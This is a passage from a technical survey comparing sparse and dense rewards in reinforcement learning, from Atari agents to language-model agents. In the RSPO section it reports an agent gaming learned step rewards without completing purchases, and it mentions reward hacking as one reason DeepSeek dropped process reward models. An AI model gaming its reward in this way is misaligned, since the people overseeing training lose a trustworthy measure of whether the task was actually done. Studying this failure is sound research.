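Kulkarni and colleagues added a second level to DQN. A meta-controller picks an object on the screen as a sub-goal, and a controller chooses joystick actions until the explorer reaches it or dies. The controller is rewarded for reaching the object, while the meta-controller's reward is the game's points. This is the manager and worker arrangement of feudal reinforcement learning, with a neural network at each level.

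For the first 2.3 million or so training steps, the meta-controller picked objects at random while the controller practised reaching them. Both then trained together for another 2 million steps. The controller learned to reach easy objects first, such as a nearby ladder, and later the key. By the end, the agent was earning about 400 points per game, the combined value of the key and one door.

However, Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom detector that found the ladders, doors and key in the image, so the agent didn't have to discover that these objects mattered. The researchers acknowledge that playing the whole game would require an agent that can find such objects by itself, remember what it has done, and abandon a sub-goal halfway.

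They also tested the idea on a problem small enough to calculate by hand. Six states form a row, and the agent starts in the second. Moving left always works, while moving right works half of the time and otherwise takes the agent left. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the first state, and the reward is 1 if it has visited the sixth state and 0.01 if it hasn't. Ordinary Q-learning learned to go straight to the first state for 0.01. The two-level agent, which could choose any state as a sub-goal, averaged about 0.13. An agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state in one attempt out of five, so the best possible average is about 0.21. Here the ordinary learner did receive rewards from the start, but it learned to collect the easy reward instead of the better one.

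### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore solved Montezuma's Revenge without hand-chosen sub-goals. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes earlier failures to two problems. An agent may leave a promising area and lose track of it (detachment), or it may fail to get back because it keeps taking random actions on the way (derailment). Derailment becomes more likely as the route gets longer.

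Go-Explore avoids both by keeping an archive of the places it has reached:

1. Pick a state from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Take up to 100 random actions from there.
4. Add any new states to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If a known state now has a shorter or higher-scoring route, keep the better route.

Go-Explore keeps its archive manageable by shrinking each screen image to a coarse grey picture and treating all screens that shrink to the same picture as one "cell".

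The result is a list of actions that works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second phase therefore uses these recordings to train a neural network to play while the game randomly repeats some of the agent's actions. The agent starts near the end of a recording, and the starting point moves back as the agent improves, a curriculum that always keeps the reward close.

| Method | Help beyond the game's score | Score |
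| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | None | 0 |
| Hierarchical DQN | Object detector | About 400 |
| Average human player | | 4,753 |
| Best earlier method under the stricter test rules | | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore | Saved games | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, returning by playing | Explorer's position, room, level and keys | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore | Saved games and the same information | 1,731,645 |

The first two scores come from easier test conditions than Go-Explore's, which makes the gap more striking. The highest score also exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million.

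The game's scoring rules were the same for every method, so a better verifier can't explain the improvement. Go-Explore succeeded because it turned one very long search into many short ones. Unlike a manager and worker, it also didn't need a way to judge whether a half-finished attempt was on the right path, because it kept every new kind of state. Saved games weren't essential, since the version that returned to earlier states by playing still beat the human average by a wide margin, though it was given the explorer's position and keys.

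Storing new states and returning to them was not enough by itself. *Go-Explore* describes an earlier method that also did this but scored only about 1,000. Two likely reasons are that its memory had a fixed size and that the method recognised a place only if nearly every pixel matched, including those of moving enemies.

Ecoffet and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. PPO never earned that reward in a billion frames of training. An agent given bonuses for visiting new states never earned it either, even though it trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found successful attempts for all four shelves, and the networks trained on those attempts succeeded in 99% of trials. However, Go-Explore's cells included hand-chosen information,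 such as whether the gripper was holding the object.

### Learning from goals reached by accident

An agent can learn from a failed attempt how to reach the state in which that attempt ended. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a puzzle in which the agent sees a row of n bits and a target row. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n actions. It gets a reward of −1 for every step on which the row doesn't match the target.

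An attempt can pass through at most n of the 2ⁿ possible rows of n bits. An agent that ignores the target therefore reaches it at most once in about 630 attempts with 13 bits, and once in about 22 trillion attempts with 50 bits. DQN could solve the puzzle only up to 13 bits, although comparing two rows of 50 bits is hardly more work than comparing two rows of 13.

Suppose the agent in a four-bit puzzle starts at 0000, must reach 1111, and flips bits 1, 3, 1 and 4. It passes through 1000, 1010 and 0010, then ends at 0011, so the attempt fails. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt twice, once with the real target and once as if the target had been 0011. In the second copy the last step succeeds, and the agent learns that flipping bit 4 of 0010 produces 0011. The network receives the target as an input, so what it learns about one target can help it reach others. With hindsight experience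 replay, DQN solved puzzles of up to 50 bits.

The method also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a distant spot, or lift a box to a point in the air. With a pass-or-fail reward, the learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly when it used relabelling and none when it didn't. For the lifting task, though, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper.

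Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried replacing the pass-or-fail reward with several rewards based on the box's distance from the target. No agent trained on these rewards learned any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. The researchers suggest that the distance reward didn't match the test for success, and that punishing bad pushes taught some agents not to touch the box. The denser rewards therefore did worse than a sparse one with relabelling, although a more carefully designed reward might have worked.

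In the robot experiments, four or eight relabelled copies per real one worked best, and more than eight made performance worse. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar limit when they added relabelling to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with search. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled samples, but too many made it forget earlier experience and become less stable.

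The original method needs a learner that can use actions chosen for a different goal, as DQN can. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, normally learn only from the current policy's attempts at the stated goal. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) adapts relabelling to these methods. With 8 bits, ordinary policy gradients also learned the puzzle. One hindsight version learned it over 400 batches sooner, but its performance later deteriorated. With 16 bits, learning with hindsight was stable and efficient.

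Relabelling depends heavily on easy judging, because the verifier has to check for success at any goal the agent might reach by accident, as well as the assigned one. A simulator can do this because every position of the box is a possible target, but a test suite for one software bug can't, because a patch that fails the tests rarely happens to fix another bug that has tests.

### Why hierarchy helped

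Dividing an agent into managers and workers could help for several reasons, and successes like that of Kulkarni and colleagues don't show which ones matter. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these reasons using a simulated four-legged robot. Its four tasks were to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, and push a small block to a target with and without a maze. Hierarchical agents did well on all four within 10 million steps, while ordinary "flat" agents made almost no progress.

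Nachum and colleagues considered four explanations. The manager decides only once every ten steps, which could make learning or exploration easier. It also chooses positions to walk to instead of forces on the robot's joints, which could help with either one.

They first varied how many steps each of the manager's decisions lasted, separately for learning and for collecting experience. For learning, anything longer than one step was enough. Longer decisions while collecting experience helped on three of the four tasks, but even with one-step decisions the hierarchical agent often did much better than an agent without a hierarchy.

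A flat "shadow" agent then learned partly from the hierarchical agent's experience, which made up 30% of its training data. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, whereas it should have lagged behind if hierarchy mainly made learning easier. The shadow agent did best with multi-step rewards, which add up the actual rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate of the rest. Multi-step rewards alone didn't help a flat agent that had to collect its own experience.

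Finally, they tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one flat agent to earn the task's reward and another to walk to random positions, and switches between them every few steps.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five flat agents to earn the task's reward and picks one at random every few steps.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse at pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse at pushing the obstacle aside.

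Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped mainly through better exploration. The strongest evidence is that the shadow agent learned from good experience without a manager. The conclusion covers only a few hierarchical designs and one kind of robot. They didn't test whether a worker's skills carry over to new tasks, which could be a separate advantage of hierarchy.

Many comparisons lack such controls. For example, in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026) report that a two-level agent beat a flat one at simulated search and rescue. But its lower level also earned a reward at every step for getting closer to its sub-goal, so the result doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

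### Long horizons with plenty of data

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent with enough good recordings can learn a long task without help from shorter horizons, as it should if exploration were the only obstacle. They used offline learning, in which the agent learns from fixed recordings and never acts during training. The tasks were moving several cubes with a robot arm, two versions of a button puzzle, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each task, 1,000 times the usual amount.

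The researchers also removed other difficulties by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and dropping test goals that might have required going beyond the data. To check the recordings, they confirmed that the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, using data from the same script.

Park and colleagues trained four standard methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps of data. None solved all four tasks, and performance often levelled off far below 100%. All four methods failed completely on the hardest cube task, even with a billion steps. Using a network with 591 million parameters, about 35 times the size of the original, improved performance on some tasks but not to the point of mastery. Nine sets of changes to the training set-up didn't fix the problem either.

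They blame much of this on temporal-difference learning, which bases each value estimate on the estimate for the next state, so errors can add up along the chain. To isolate the effect, they used a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states, each with one correct action. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The recorded data covered every state and action, so the agent didn't have to discover the correct sequence by exploring.

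One version of DQN updated each estimate from the next state, and the other from the state 64 steps later. The one-step version got worse faster as the lock got longer. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern. If each update along the lock adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the estimate at the start of a 4,096-state lock is off by about 410 with one-step updates, but only about 6 with 64-step updates.

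Multi-step updates improved final performance on the robot tasks and increased the gains from additional data. Park and colleagues also introduced SHARSA, which learns by imitation to propose sub-goals and uses value estimates to choose among them. It shortens the horizon for both the value estimates and the policy's decisions, and it generally performed best, even with the smaller networks. They describe horizon reduction as "unlocking" the benefits of more data but claim only "non-trivial performance" on some tasks, so shorter horizons didn't make every task easy.

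These results are consistent with those of Nachum and colleagues, who also found that multi-step rewards mattered once the agent had good experience. Exploration determines whether the recordings contain a success. Even when the recordings contain all the necessary information, a method that relies on its own estimates may fail to learn from them if the horizon is long.

Shortening the horizon can also discard information. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct tasks in which a shorter horizon makes the best policy impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. In one task, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each step but triggers a large penalty at the end. With 51 steps and a penalty of 100, always acting greedily gives a total of −49, while always acting patiently gives 0. A learner trained only on rewards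 from before the penalty will prefer the greedy policy.

Such a learner has no information about the penalty, so the result is unsurprising, but it shows a real risk of training on short excerpts. A short horizon is safe only if the training signal at its end reflects later consequences. The risk is smaller with the multi-step updates that Park and colleagues used, because these add an estimate of what happens after the 64th step.

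### Sub-goals from language models

Kulkarni and colleagues had to build an object detector to supply sub-goals, but a language model can now propose them from a description of the task. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison tested this in two small grid worlds in *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026). In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. In Unlock-to-Unlock, it has to get through two locked doors, with the second key behind the first door.

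In the SKILL-LR system, a language model proposes several lists of sub-goals. The researchers train an agent with each list and keep the best one. The language model then writes functions that score progress towards the current sub-goal. A second network learns to predict the final return from those scores, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction, as in RUDDER. An image model identifies which sub-goal is active.

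For DoorKey, three sub-goals worked better than a list of five that also included "navigate to the key" and "navigate to the door". This again suggests that a few checkpoints can be enough.

The agents all trained with PPO but received different rewards:

| Reward | DoorKey (4 runs) | Unlock-to-Unlock (3 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final reward only | Slowest, but reached the maximum | All runs trained, slowly |
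| RUDDER | Strong in the end, slower than SKILL-LR | No run completed |
| Language-model scores without sub-goals (LaRe) | Slower and less stable than SKILL-LR | 1 run completed |
| SKILL-LR scoring the whole task at once | Slower and less stable than SKILL-LR | 1 run completed |
| SKILL-LR | Near the maximum within a few hundred thousand frames | All runs trained, with the best results |

On DoorKey, sub-goals sped up learning, but the agent with only the final reward eventually caught up and sometimes exceeded SKILL-LR by about 5%. A sparse reward with a perfect check was enough on this grid, where a random agent can occasionally reach the goal because the grid is small.

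The harder task offers weaker evidence for SKILL-LR's advantage over the other reward methods, because those methods' prediction networks broke down numerically. These failures show that the implementations were unstable, but not necessarily that the rewards were less informative. Each task also had only three or four runs. A language model chose the sub-goals, but the image model learned to recognise them from labels based on the game's internal record of keys and doors. Outside a simulator, those labels would have to come from another source.

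### From random agents to pretrained ones

Agents that began with random behaviour needed more than an easy check to learn. DQN and Go-Explore played for the same points, and the puzzle with 50 bits had the same kind of check as the one with 13. Agents learned when they could reach a success by chance, return to a promising state, or treat a failure as a success at something else. These results qualify Wei's prediction that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Agents eventually solved Montezuma's Revenge, but only after researchers found a better way to explore.

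A pretrained model usually has much better coverage than a random agent. If it already passes often enough, outcome rewards can work from the beginning, as they did for the agent that Golubev and colleagues trained. The results from games therefore apply to tasks that a pretrained model also almost never passes, such as the mathematics problems that Fu and colleagues' base model failed in all 16 attempts. They don't show that long tasks in general are untrainable from a final reward.

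The remedies carry over only partly to software. A coding agent can return to a saved copy of a project, much as Go-Explore returns to a saved game. But Go-Explore could keep every new kind of screen it found, while a software project has endless new states, most of them broken. The agent would need some way to tell which saved versions are worth returning to, which again requires judging unfinished work.

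The errors that Park and colleagues studied are less of a concern for GRPO, which uses the actual final reward and doesn't build one value estimate on another. PPO's critic can have these errors, depending on how many steps of actual reward it uses before relying on an estimate.

Hierarchy may also help a pretrained agent less than it helped the four-legged robot. The robot's manager helped by choosing meaningful destinations instead of small forces on the joints. A language model that can write "run the tests" already explores through meaningful actions, each of which may involve hundreds of elementary operations. None of these experiments directly tested whether hierarchy helps such an agent less, because even in SKILL-LR the language model supplied only the sub-goals and rewards, while the agent had to learn to act from scratch.

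## Language-model experiments that vary how often rewards arrive

A language model that already succeeds at a task on some attempts may need rewards for intermediate steps less than the game-playing agents did. A fair way to test this is to train the same model on the same task several times, changing only the reward between runs.

Researchers call a reward "dense" either because it arrives more often, for example after every action, or because a single reward at the end is more detailed, so that a nearly correct result scores higher than a useless one. A detailed final score lets GRPO learn from a group of failed attempts, as point matching does, but it doesn't show which actions within an attempt were good.

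The debate about language models began with school mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K to compare feedback on the final answer alone with feedback on the reasoning steps. Both produced about equally few wrong answers, and final-answer feedback needed less labelling. But to get correct reasoning, the researchers needed either step labels or a learned reward model that approximated them. Their best result cut reasoning errors among correct answers to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

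*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested whether labels for each step help a reward model choose among finished solutions. A fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, and a separate reward model picked one. A reward model trained on human labels for each step picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The paper is often cited as evidence that process rewards train better models, but it did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so it doesn't show how well a model would learn from step labels.

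### Four rewards for the same travel plan

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, varied the detail of the reward but not its timing. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent might have to plan a seven-day trip for two through three cities in Texas, for at most $5,000 and without flights. The agent looks up transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions with six tools, then writes an itinerary. A program checks it against eight commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and against the user's own demands. An attempt succeeds only if the plan meets all of them. (A language model first converts the itinerary into a fixed format, so the check isn't entirely mechanical.)

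The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, these models passed at most 0.1% of test requests, so an outcome reward would have had almost no successes to reinforce. Fine-tuning on 1,198 successful attempts by a larger model raised their pass rates to between 6.9% and 19.7%. The agents could make up to 60 tool calls, but those successful attempts averaged 9.2 calls and about 10,300 tokens, so the horizon was short in tool calls.

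GRPO training then used 1,000 new requests, eight attempts at each, and one of four rewards:

- Success gives 1 if the plan meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.
- Macro gives one point for meeting all the commonsense rules, one for meeting all the user's demands, and a third for doing both.
- Sum adds partial scores for the share of requirements that the plan meets in each group.
- Curriculum uses Sum for the first two passes through the data, Macro for the next two and Success for the last.

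A plan that repeats one restaurant but is otherwise perfect gets 0 from Success, 1 from Macro and a higher score from Sum.

The first figure in each cell is the success rate on 1,000 TravelPlanner requests. The second is the average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the model had not trained on and answered using a Wikipedia search tool.

| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
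| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fine-tuned only) | 6.9% / 11.5% | 12.2% / 30.7% | 19.7% / 41.9% |
| Success | 33.8% / 21.8% | 46.6% / 31.6% | 60.9% / 38.7% |
| Macro | 30.1% / 25.6% | 48.2% / 34.2% | 58.9% / 42.9% |
| Sum | 33.1% / 24.3% | 47.0% / 31.6% | 62.8% / 36.7% |
| Curriculum | 34.9% / 16.9% | 49.9% / 35.0% | 57.0% / 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the best reward depends on the size of the model. Curriculum ranked first for the two smaller models and last for the largest, for which Sum ranked first. They suggest that smaller models need staged guidance, while the largest can use detailed feedback directly.

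They also conclude that outcome-only feedback is insufficient because Success never came first, but the results don't support a conclusion that strong. Success came second for both the smallest and the largest model and was never more than 3.3 points behind the best reward. With 1,000 test requests, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of requests alone, and retraining the model could add more variation. The 5.8-point gap between Sum and Curriculum at 7 billion parameters is harder to attribute to the choice of requests.

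A pass-or-fail reward could compete because the models already passed often enough. At the start of training, if every request were equally hard, about 56% of the smallest model's groups of eight would contain no pass, compared with 35% for the middle model and 17% for the largest. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the true shares were probably higher, but all three models had successes to learn from.

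Scores on factual questions don't consistently rise or fall with reward density either. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.9% to 36.7% after training with Sum, which Wu and colleagues attribute to "overly dense" rewards, but it also fell by 3.2 points with Success, the sparsest reward. Only Macro raised the model's score. For the smallest model, Curriculum produced the best travel plans but the smallest gain on factual questions.

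Other training choices mattered more than the reward. Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, trained with the Curriculum reward, had a success rate of 25.9% after training on hard requests only and 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. That difference is about seven times the gap between the best and worst rewards for the same model. Partial credit early in training didn't make up for the missing easy requests, which fits the relay that Huang and colleagues describe. For the smallest model, two variants of GRPO designed to explore more scored 36.9% and 37.5% with the Macro reward, against 30.1% for ordinary GRPO, but at 7 billion parameters ordinary GRPO did better than both.

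### Partial credit when success is rare

The travel agents started with a usable pass rate. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, which rewarded models for producing a particular quotation, also tested partial credit on a problem that the model rarely solved. The problem, from the 2025 AIME, asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

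12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 117.

One version of the training rewarded only the correct answer. In the other, a language model checked each finished solution for five milestones. Setting up the factorisation earned 0.05. Later milestones earned more, up to 0.25 for noticing the double-counted pair, so that the model being trained would not learn to reach only the easy ones. The five together were worth 0.6. An answer of 118, which misses only the double counting, also earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1.

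They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how often each solved the problem in 128 attempts:

| Starting model | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit made a very large difference to the unmodified model but almost none to the model that already solved the problem a quarter of the time. Both rewards arrived once, at the end, so the difference came from how detailed the reward was, not how often it arrived.

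However, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same single problem. A model could do well by learning to write the answer, 117, and a trainer who knows the answer could teach it that directly. The researchers found that the model combined partial steps into solutions unlike the one they had used for fine-tuning, which suggests that it learned more than the answer. But they consulted this problem's solution to write the milestones, and few training problems get that much attention.

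Partial credit also helped with the quotation. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model initially produced the quotation in about 0.5% of attempts. A pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.0%, and a reward for how closely the text resembled the quotation raised it to 48.8%. However, the pass-or-fail reward sometimes worked despite a low starting rate. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% on the quotation, slightly below the 3.9% on the AIME problem, and reached 99.9% without partial credit after a plateau of about 40 updates.

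The researchers claim that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. Their results support this for starting rates of 0.5% and 3.9%, but models that began at 0% stayed there with either reward. On the AIME problem, the model fine-tuned away from the answer learned from partial credit, and its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most it could earn without the right answer. It had apparently learned to reach the milestones or to answer 118, and then it stopped improving.

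*LongRLVR* (2026) argues that the final answer to a question about a long document can also be a poor guide to how well the model found the relevant passages, which it has to do before it can reason about them. Suppose the answer depends on three passages, and the model finds each one 20% of the time, independently. It finds all three in only 0.8% of attempts. Finding the first passage helps only if the model also finds the other two, so it raises the chance of a correct answer by 4 percentage points. If the model found each of the others 90% of the time, finding the first would add 81 points.

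The training signal for finding evidence is therefore weakest when the model is worst at finding it. *LongRLVR* adds a separate reward for selecting the right passages, so the model is rewarded for the first one it selects even if it misses the rest. To give this reward, the trainer must know which passages are relevant as well as the correct answer.

### A check on every move

Puzzles allow a stricter test, because a program can judge every move. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B on three of them, with a solver grading each move:

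- In Sokoban, the player pushes three boxes onto targets in a 7 × 7 room. The solver searches for the shortest solutions and approves any move that lies on one.
- In Sudoku, the player fills 40 blanks. The solver knows the solution and approves correct entries in the cells that the visible numbers constrain most.
- In Minesweeper, the player uncovers a 5 × 5 board with five mines. The solver works out the chance of a mine in each cell from the visible clues and approves certain moves, or the least risky guess if nothing is certain.

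A move that the solver approves earns 1, any other legal move earns 0, and an illegal move earns −1. At each position the model proposes four moves, and the training program compares their scores and continues the game from one of the highest-scoring moves. The solver therefore both grades the moves and steers the model towards promising positions during training, but it is not used in the final tests.

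The comparison included two other methods. GRPO used only the final result. VinePPO also gave credit for each move, but without a solver. It estimated the value of each position by having the model finish the game from there three times.

| Method | Sokoban solved | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, final result only | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
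| VinePPO, credit from extra attempts | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Solver grades every move | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Solver plays by itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

Training with the solver's grades scored much higher on all three puzzles. A Sudoku with 40 blanks takes at least 40 moves, and a single wrong entry spoils the final result, so the task is close to the lock in which every step must succeed, where step grades should help most. Yuan and colleagues matched the number of moves that GRPO and their own method sampled at the start of each game but not the total computation, so the comparison isn't perfectly equal. Each score comes from one trained model, tested on 500 games.

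A separate test on Sokoban removed both the solver's steering and the comparison of four moves from the same position, but kept the solver's grades. The success rate fell from 28.4% to 22.6%, still well above GRPO's 12.2%, so most of the gain came from the grades.

The advantage of the solver's grades was smaller outside the puzzles. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics together with all three games, using either GRPO or the solver's grades for the games. The average over seven general reasoning benchmarks was 51.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with the grades. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the success rate was 11.0% with GRPO and 16.1% with the grades. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average score, which gives partial credit for partly suitable purchases, was 32.8% with GRPO and 42.0% with the grades, but both models fully completed under 2% of the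 tasks.

Most tasks have no solver, so Yuan and colleagues also tried using a stronger language model instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and rewarded actions that matched those of DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same situation. On new airline tasks, the success rate was 46.4%, compared with 34.8% for GRPO. On new shop tasks, it was 55.3%, compared with 43.4%. The airline test had only 23 tasks, with three attempts at each.

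Results were more mixed on customer service tasks for a phone company, which neither method used in training. GRPO reduced the original model's success rate from 20.2% to 13.5%, while matching the stronger model's actions raised it slightly, to 22.5%. But the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with a stronger one is close to imitation. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the stronger model's actions, without reinforcement learning, might have worked as well. The same question applies to the method of Yuan and colleagues, who acknowledge that they did not compare it with direct imitation of the solver.

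### Exploring with one reward and optimising another

Without a solver or a stronger model, trainers often learn step rewards from final results, and the learned rewards can be wrong. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to assign step rewards that add up to the final result, a method much like the least-squares procedure that Jia and colleagues analysed. When they trained a shopping agent only on these rewards, its average step reward kept rising, but its success rate in WebShop rose and then fell. The agent had found ways to earn step rewards without completing the purchase. DeepSeek gave up on process reward models for R1 partly because of this kind of reward hacking.

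RSPO keeps the learned rewards but uses them only to find new behaviour:

1. Copy the current agent and train the copy on step rewards for three updates.
2. Let the copy attempt some tasks.
3. Discard the step rewards for those attempts and record the final results instead.
4. Train the original agent on final results for three updates. Seven-eighths of each batch are its own attempts, and the rest are the copy's most successful ones.
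5. Repeat with the updated agent.

If the step rewards lead the copy to a bad strategy, its attempts fail and the original agent mostly doesn't train on them. If they lead the copy to a success that the original agent would not have found, the original agent can learn from it.

Liu and colleagues added RSPO to several training methods. These are the success rates for PPO and GRPO, averaged over three runs:

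| Model and method | ALFWorld, without and with RSPO | WebShop, without and with RSPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 69.0% → 74.7% | 65.1% → 70.6% |
| 1.5 billion, PPO | 68.0% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 78.4% → 80.2% | 68.5% → 75.0% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 80.7% → 83.1% | 70.6% → 74.0% |

The gains were mostly smaller for the larger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that it already tries a wider variety of approaches and so needs less help to explore.

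RSPO and plain GRPO used the same amount of data in each update, but RSPO generated more attempts. For every three updates, plain GRPO ran 384 attempts, while RSPO ran 896, of which 336 were with the original agent and 560 with the copy. Part of RSPO's improvement could therefore come from running more than twice as many attempts.

One control experiment for RSPO trained the copy on final results instead of step rewards but kept the rest of the procedure, including the extra attempts. With this change, the smaller model's success rate in WebShop was 64.1%, about the same as plain GRPO's 65.1% and below RSPO's 70.6%. So the step rewards seem to have contributed something that the extra attempts did not, though individual runs varied by four or five points.

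The benefit disappeared when the copy was trained for five or ten updates at a time instead of three. It also disappeared when a lot of random noise was added to the step rewards, which lowered the success rate from 66.4% to 60.9%, slightly below GRPO's 61.7% in the same tests. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that RSPO tolerates noisy rewards, because training didn't collapse. The drop also shows that the step rewards need some accuracy to be worth using.

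### Forty interactions and one score

An agent can learn a fairly long task without rewards for individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions that a program can call. A typical task is to find out from text messages how much the user owes two friends and then pay them. The agent repeatedly writes a piece of code and reads the output, for up to 40 interactions during training.

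Training used only 24 scenarios, each with three variants. The agent attempted every task six times and received one score at the end of each attempt. The researchers call this score a task-completion reward, but it gave partial credit because it was the share of tests that the attempt passed. The tests checked whether the agent had made the requested changes, avoided unwanted ones and given the right answer.

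Their method, LOOP, gives every action in an attempt the same credit, as GRPO does. It doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and it makes several updates from each batch of attempts. The final tests required every check to pass:

| Method | Normal test tasks | Harder tasks with new apps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| PPO with a critic | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
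| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |
| OpenAI o1, without AppWorld training | 61.9% | 36.7% |

The agent also developed better working habits that were not directly rewarded. It looked up documentation 4.7 times per attempt instead of 3.0, and it gave up after a failed call about a third as often. It had often used made-up placeholder passwords, and the word "dummy" became about six times rarer in its output. Each of these habits raises the chance of passing, so a final score can reinforce them over many attempts.

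Chen and colleagues at Apple attribute part of the success of training on so few scenarios to variety in the agent's attempts. In 100 attempts at one task after training, the agent succeeded 98 times and used 94 different sequences of calls. The model's initial ability also mattered. It passed 39% of the normal test tasks before training, so many groups of attempts probably included both good and bad results.

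The study didn't test step rewards, so it doesn't show that they would have been useless. It did test another form of detailed guidance, fine-tuning on reference solutions that the researchers had converted into step-by-step examples. This reduced the model's score on normal tasks from 39.2% to 6.2%. A worked solution contains far more information than a test score, but it helps only if the model can use it in its own attempts.

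### More rewards or more information

VinePPO spreads final results over individual steps without adding any knowledge about the task, and it scored below GRPO on all three puzzles. This suggests that frequency itself is not the main advantage of step rewards. A likely reason for the lower scores is that VinePPO's step credit carries little information when successes are rare. In Sudoku, the untrained model solved none of 500 test games, but its true pass rate could still have been around 0.5%. At that rate, GRPO, which started 256 games per update, would have seen about one success in each update. VinePPO estimates a position's value from three attempts, which would nearly always fail, so almost every move would get the same credit.

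PPO with a critic, which also credits steps separately, did worse on AppWorld than LOOP, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers say PPO was less stable and needed more tuning.

Yuan and colleagues ran a more direct test by corrupting the solver's grades in Sokoban. Grades arrived just as often, but each grade for a legal move had a 20% or 40% chance of being swapped between 1 and 0. Success fell from 28.4% to 14.6% with 20% swapping and 16.8% with 40%, not much above GRPO's 12.2%. At least half of the benefit over the untrained model depended on the grades' accuracy rather than their frequency.

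Unexpectedly, 40% corruption did no worse than 20%. The average difference in score between approved moves and other legal moves shrinks to 0.6 at 20% corruption and to 0.2 at 40%, so learning should have become much harder. The gap between 14.6% and 16.8% is small enough to be chance. Penalties for illegal moves also stayed accurate in both versions and may account for some of the remaining improvement. The corruption affected both the steering of games and the grades, so the test doesn't separate those effects.

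RSPO is the best evidence here that rewards learned from final results can still help. These rewards improved exploration but failed as the sole objective. Jia and colleagues' equivalence theorem allows for such rewards in principle, but in practice they contain errors, which an agent may exploit if it trains on them for long enough.

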